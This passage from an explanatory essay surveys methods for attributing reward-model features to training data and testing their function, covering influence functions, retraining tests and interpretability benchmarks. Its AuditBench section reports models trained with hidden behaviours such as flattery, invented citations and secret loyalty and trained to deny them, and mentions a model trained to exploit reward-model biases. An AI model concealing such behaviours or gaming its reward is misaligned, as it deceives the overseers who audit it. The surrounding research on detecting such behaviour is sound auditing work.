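The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on z, and the minus sign reverses it because training lowers the loss. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the estimated movement in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The last gradient, ∇m(θ), converts the movement of the weights into a change in m.

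The link feature's weight, *a*, is convenient for checking the formula because it is a single number. It settled at −1.55, where the 940 pairs that count against links balance the 199 exceptions, and H is about 164. For one more pair with the link in the chosen response, the gradient is −0.825, so the formula predicts that *a* will rise by 0.825/164 ≈ 0.0050. The exact change is ln(200/199), which is also 0.0050. One more pair with the link in the rejected response would lower *a* by only 0.0011, so each exception has nearly five times as much influence as each pair that fits the rule.

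The formula describes small changes and can be badly wrong about large ones, as the same example shows. If we remove all 199 exceptions, *a* will fall without limit, because nothing will be left to oppose the other 940 pairs. Adding up the individual influences predicts that it will fall by only 1, to −2.55. Further errors arise in real networks, because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum and H is far too large to compute exactly.

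Researchers have applied influence functions to reward models, but mainly to explain the models' overall performance. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measures how each preference pair affects a reward model's performance on a small validation set. If experts labelled that set, the scores show which training labels agree with the experts' strategies, and other raters can learn from this. Explaining a feature requires a measurement m that depends on that feature.

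Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, do this for parts of language models. They choose a measure of how well one part does a particular thing, and calculate gradients only for that part's weights. They mostly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B after the next A. The examples with the most influence on these heads were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of repeated nonsense.

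Unlike most attribution studies, this one checked its estimates by retraining the models, Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads appear. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, and adding extra copies of those examples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had almost no effect. Artificial examples with the same repetitive patterns also increased induction, by 12.3% on the study's measure in the smallest model.

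But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed the influential examples or duplicated them. The heads kept developing even when the researchers discarded 95% of the training examples in part of that stretch. The most influential examples therefore affect how fast a head develops more than whether it develops at all. The link feature is similar, since each of the 940 pairs has the same small influence and the feature would still develop without any one of them. A list of influential examples is evidence about what a part is for mainly if the examples share a property, such as repetition, that explains how the part lowers the loss.

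The method also misses some of an example's influence, because it counts direct effects on a part's own weights but not effects through earlier parts. Induction heads depend on other heads that keep track of the previous token, so an example could help an induction head by improving those heads, and the method would not count it. The same would happen in a reward model if preference pairs changed an early feature on which the link feature depends. Chen, Luo and Pan gave only a few illustrative examples for SAE features and did not study reward models.

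### From a concept to the data behind it

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a direction in activation space, such as an SAE feature, instead of the weights of one part. Here m is the strength of the direction on a test input. The researchers had noticed that ordinary influence functions, which measure influence on a particular output, often pick out training examples that share its words rather than its meaning. For a chatbot's advice on revenge that mentioned privacy and free speech, the ordinary method picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the new one picked out data about crime and oppression.

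The researchers tested the method on language models that had become generally malicious after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. Each dataset was half bad and half harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction that represents "evil", removed the most influential ones, and retrained the model. This reduced malicious answers on all four datasets, and by more than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole set.

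Kowal and colleagues also tried a much faster method, which measures how strongly the direction is active on each training example. This is a search by response profile and uses no training history. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It sometimes failed when the training data looked unlike the behaviour they were trying to explain, as when wrong answers to mathematics problems made a model malicious. However, it did best on a real collection of chatbot conversations. A model trained on the 5% of the data ranked safest by this method followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its score for malicious behaviour was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

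Finding the training examples that activate a feature may be enough for an engineer who wants to clean a dataset. It is less useful for finding a selected effect, because a feature can be active on an example that played no part in why training kept the feature, as when both responses in a pair contain links.

### When the history is missing

Computing time is a serious obstacle to the full method. At 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, scoring the roughly 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF for a single feature would take more than two days, not counting the time needed to compute the inverse of H. To stay within its computing budget, the reward-model project described in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) kept only about 8,500 pairs of summaries, each with at least one very short summary, and discarded the original texts. A reward model trained this way can't learn to judge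 whether a summary is accurate, so its features may serve different purposes from those of a model that is given the original texts.

Training records often don't exist or aren't public. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. But Christian and colleagues have published the checkpoints of their own reward models, and the Pythia models come with checkpoints too.

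For many other open reward models, the base language model is available but the training checkpoints are not. Comparing the reward model with its base model can show that a feature was present before preference training, or that its response profile changed afterwards. But if a link feature fires the same way in both models, the comparison can't show whether its negative weight comes from the labels or from an accident of geometry.

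## How an assignment of function can be tested

The four views of function make different claims about a feature, and evidence for one may not help establish the others. Researchers should therefore decide which claim they are making before choosing a test.

### Matching tests to claims

| Test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Predict where the feature will fire on new text | What the feature responds to |
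| Predict how the output will change, then alter the feature and check | The feature's causal role |
| Edit one property of a text and leave the rest alone | Which of several properties that usually occur together matters |
| Retrain without the examples said to have produced the feature | The feature's selected effect |
| Compare the description with rival descriptions | Any of the above |

A network's makers have to state their purpose, because no experiment on the network can show what it was. Tests can then show how well the feature serves that purpose.

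Tests of where a feature fires penalize different mistakes in its description. In detection and fuzzing, a description that is too narrow scores badly because it misses some of the text that activates the feature, but *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that a slightly broad one can still score well. In a measure called clarity, a language model writes new examples from the description and researchers check whether they activate the feature. This penalizes descriptions that are too broad, but a description that is too narrow can still score well. If a feature fires on all web addresses, the description "addresses of online shops" would score well on clarity and badly on detection, so it is safer to use both.

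For interventions, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose three standard measures. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that disappears when researchers remove the feature:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the feature) / (performance with it).

Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers keep the feature and replace all other activations with reference values. Specificity compares the feature's effect on the behaviour of interest with its total effect on that behaviour and several others. A feature with high necessity but low specificity may be one the whole network depends on rather than one with a particular function.

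The necessity formula can understate a feature's importance. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, but only 50% after researchers remove a feature, which is no better than guessing. The feature's necessity is then only 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both accuracies before taking the ratio would give 1. Barez and colleagues also recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison, to show whether removing the feature does more damage than removing that much of the network normally would.

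*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes an ideal edit to a text as one that changes a single property, along with whatever that property affects, and keeps everything else fixed. It calls such edits intractable and uses approximate rewrites by a language model instead. These rewrites can change other properties too. For example, a language model that removes a link may also tidy the grammar, and the reward model may give the text a higher score because of the grammar.

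*RATE* (2024) rewrites the text twice to correct for unintended changes introduced by rewriting. Suppose a response with a link scores 0.2, a rewrite without the link scores 1.5, and a second rewrite that puts the link back scores 0.6. The original and the second rewrite both contain the link, so the 0.4-point difference between them must come from other changes. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives a better estimate of the link's effect (a 0.9-point drop) than comparing the original with the first rewrite (a 1.3-point drop). To test a feature, researchers should also record its activation on each version, because the score could change for reasons unrelated to the feature.

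Retraining is the most direct test of a selected effect, but researchers must choose carefully which examples to remove. In the link data, removing only the 940 pairs that count against links would leave the 199 exceptions, which would push the weight above zero. Removing all 1,139 is a cleaner test because no remaining pair pushes the weight either way. If the new model still penalises links, those labels can't be the whole explanation. Researchers should also retrain without 1,139 random pairs for comparison, and check whether the feature fails to develop or, as in the data-removal experiments on induction heads, only develops later.

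A test of rival descriptions needs inputs on which their predictions differ, as the controls for solution completeness showed. If two descriptions disagree on only 12 of 400 test passages, the worse one can be wrong on all 12 and still be right on 97% of the passages.

### Parts with known roles

These tests are hard to evaluate on a trained network because nobody knows the right answers. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) avoided this problem by building small networks and giving each of their 24 parts a role.

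Three parts were critical, each making a large contribution of its own. Three pairs were redundant, so either part could compensate if the other was missing. Three pairs were complementary and worked only when both parts were present. Two more pairs had an active part and an inactive one that could replace it. The other five parts did little or nothing.

Tomaszewski measured the effect C of a removal by how much it changed the network's output, and defined the interaction between parts i and j as

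J = C(both removed) − C(i removed) − C(j removed).

The next table uses invented numbers to show how J differs between the kinds of pair.

| Pair | Remove i | Remove j | Remove both | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two critical parts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Complementary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Removing one part at a time would miss the redundant pair, just as it would miss two link features that each compensate for the other's removal. The complementary parts would look important but could not be distinguished from critical ones.

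The main experiment used 20 networks. In each one, Tomaszewski removed every part separately, removed 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and tried eight substitutions of one part for another. A statistical model then used these results to predict the effects of interventions that had not yet been made. The table compares this model with a method that used only the single removals and assumed their effects add up. The figures for pairs are average precision, which is 1 if all true pairs come first in the ranking.

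| What the method had to find | Single removals only | With pairs and substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical parts (AUC) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Redundant pairs | 0.011 | 0.541 |
| Replaceable parts and their spares | 0.064 | 0.746 |
| Complementary pairs | 0.011 | 0.016 |

The average precision of 0.011 for redundant pairs follows from the method. If the effects of single removals simply add up, J is zero for every pair, so the method cannot rank one pair above another. Its average precision is then the share of pairs that are redundant, 3/276 ≈ 0.011. More accurate single removals would not help, because the missing information appears only when both parts are removed.

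With pairs removed, the statistical model got the sign of J right for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs but for only 18% of the complementary ones, and the experiment doesn't show why. The features' roles were also unusually clear-cut. In a trained reward model, three features might back one another up, so removing any two would still leave the third to perform their shared function.

A researcher who looked only at overall error would prefer adding up the single effects, even though that method can't detect redundancy. Most pairs of parts did not interact, so it predicted the results of new pair removals with an average error of only 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the statistical model. On a set of cases chosen because the parts did interact, its error was 0.054, compared with 0.028 for the statistical model.

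In a second experiment, Tomaszewski found that increasing the number of pair removals from 4 to 56 reduced the average error from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing pairs that looked promising, partly because the parts had similar connections and activity, was no more efficient than choosing at random. This is discouraging for work on large models, because the 56 pairs were about a fifth of the total, and a fifth of the pairs in a shortlist of 300 features would be about 9,000.

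### Rules with known descriptions

Other benchmarks test whether a method can describe what a component computes. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions, meaning rules that turn inputs into outputs, with known descriptions. They include formulas, operations on strings of letters, and imitation neurons that respond to topics such as road transport. Some have exceptions, such as a rule that gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

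In one test, language models tried to work out rules by choosing inputs, and then described each rule. The best model, GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the rules adequately, often because it found the general pattern but missed the exceptions. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do, but exceptions are still a problem for anyone describing a feature. For example, a feature that responds to links but ignores ".gov" addresses would look like a simple link detector to anyone who never tested it on a ".gov" address.

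The results depended heavily on the test. For string operations, a judge using GPT-4's verbal description correctly picked the matching example out of three 82% of the time, but GPT-4 wrote code that reproduced the operation exactly only 23% of the time. For the imitation neurons, GPT-4's score rose from 56% to 89% when it started with a list of examples that included some relevant ones. Without the list, it tended to try common words such as "apple" and "dog", which rarely activate a neuron with a specialised topic.

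*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes a similar benchmark of 130 image-recognition models. Each model gave lower scores when an attribute the researchers had chosen was missing. For example, one scored birds lower if they weren't on a beach. An AI agent proposed a description of what each model relied on, generated images with and without the attribute, and revised the description if the scores didn't match its predictions. A judge preferred its final descriptions to those of three other methods about 60% of the time.

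The researchers also made ten models that relied on two attributes. When a model required both attributes, as in a wooden bench on a beach, the agent identified both in 80% of cases. When either attribute was enough, it identified both in only 20%. Li and colleagues suspect that it stopped looking after finding one. The either-or models resemble the redundant pairs in Tomaszewski's networks, because a wooden bench still scores high when the beach behind it is replaced. To find both attributes, the agent has to test images that lack both.

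### When the published answer is wrong

For trained networks, the closest thing to a known answer is usually another researcher's description. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain parts of language models that researchers had already analysed in six published cases. The agent often agreed with the published explanations, but agreement was an unreliable measure of success.

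Some explanations were incomplete. Researchers had described one attention head as a "previous-token head", which is supposed to attend to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary passages, the head gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time.

The agent may also have relied on memory, because the model it used, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite one of the published analyses, including the positions of individual heads, without running any experiments. To test how much this mattered, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results that the agent received. Its accuracy fell sharply only once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory may explain some of its success but not all of it.

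Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to measure whether groups of heads with supposedly similar functions belonged together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups in the published analyses scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

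The swap test measures causal roles, so it can't distinguish a head that training selected from one that does the same thing by accident. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look alike in the test, whatever they compute, so researchers should first remove both together to check that the output changes.

### Planted behaviours and known feedback

Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model and test whether others can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. Some of the methods came from Anthropic's 2025 audit of a language model trained to exploit known reward-model biases. Both projects tested language models, not the reward models that might have taught them such behaviour.

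An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool had another model write varied text openings for the target model to continue, and raised success to 58.0%. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model.

This is evidence against relying on SAE features to find unknown behaviours, but it doesn't show that the features' descriptions were wrong. The tool listed the features active on 50 general prompts, which might not activate any revealing feature if the behaviour appears only in unusual situations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a good guess.

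In an earlier study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the feedback itself. They trained three small language models to write positive film reviews. They based the reward on a dictionary in which people had rated words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), so they knew the exact feedback for every word.

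They ran SAEs on the layers that training had changed most and trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate each word's reward from the SAEs' output. They then compared these estimates with the dictionary using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
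|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Even the best correlation, a tau of 0.093, is weak. Ignoring ties, it means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Some individual errors were large. For GPT-Neo, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, while the dictionary gives it 2.7.

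The results for the signs look much better, but the researchers had supplied the signs themselves. They measured how far the activations moved when a positive or negative word replaced a neutral one, and gave the distance a minus sign if the word was negative. The probe therefore learned to tell positive words from negative ones, which the language models could probably do before any feedback. The same problem affects a second experiment, in which probes distinguished preferred from dispreferred kinds of text with at least 99.8% accuracy. The researchers would need to run the same probes on the original models to show that feedback had created these patterns.

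Marks and colleagues also used GPT-4 to identify features related to positive sentiment, then removed them. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. This is modest evidence that the features had a causal role in two of the models. It doesn't show that the feedback selected them, because a model that had them before the feedback would also need them to write positive reviews.

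### One feature, several results

In this invented example, a reward model has a feature that seems to fire on apologies. In the training data, most apologies came at the start of refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and raters usually rejected refusals. Researchers want to know whether the feature is for penalising apologies or refusals, so they also test it on apologetic corrections, such as "Sorry, I misread your question. The answer is 12."

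| Test | Result | Suggested conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where the feature fires in new text | AUC of 0.96 for "apologies" and 0.95 for "refusals" | It could detect either |
| Edit responses to separate the two | It fires on 92% of apologies without refusals and 7% of refusals without apologies | It detects apologies |
| Remove the feature from refusals | Scores rise by 0.02 | It does nothing |
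| Remove the feature from apologetic corrections | Scores rise by 0.79 | It lowers the score |
| Retrain without pairs in which only one response refuses, then remove the feature from apologetic corrections | Scores rise by only 0.09 | It is for penalising refusals |
| Retrain without the same number of random pairs, then do the same | Scores rise by 0.77 | Having less data doesn't explain the change |

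The two removal results conflict because a second feature, which fires on phrases such as "I can't help with that", compensates when the apology feature is removed on refusals. Removing both features on refusals raises the score by 0.80. Apologetic corrections activate only the apology feature, so nothing compensates when it is removed.

The other results don't conflict, because they support different claims about the feature. The edited text shows that the feature responds to apologies. Retraining shows that it lowers scores mainly because raters rejected refusals. If raters had disliked apologies themselves, the remaining pairs with apologetic corrections should have preserved the penalty, provided there were enough of them. The researchers may therefore conclude that the feature detects apologies and lowers the score, and that training kept it because penalizing apologies helped predict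 which refusals raters would reject.

The engineers can't tell from these tests whether the feature is good or bad. Suppose the makers say they want to discourage needless refusals but don't object to apologetic corrections. The feature is then unnecessary on refusals, which the second feature also penalizes, and harmful on apologetic corrections, where it acts alone. Removing it would raise the scores of those corrections and barely change the penalty on refusals, so the engineers would have good reason to remove it even though it fires reliably and has a clear selected effect.
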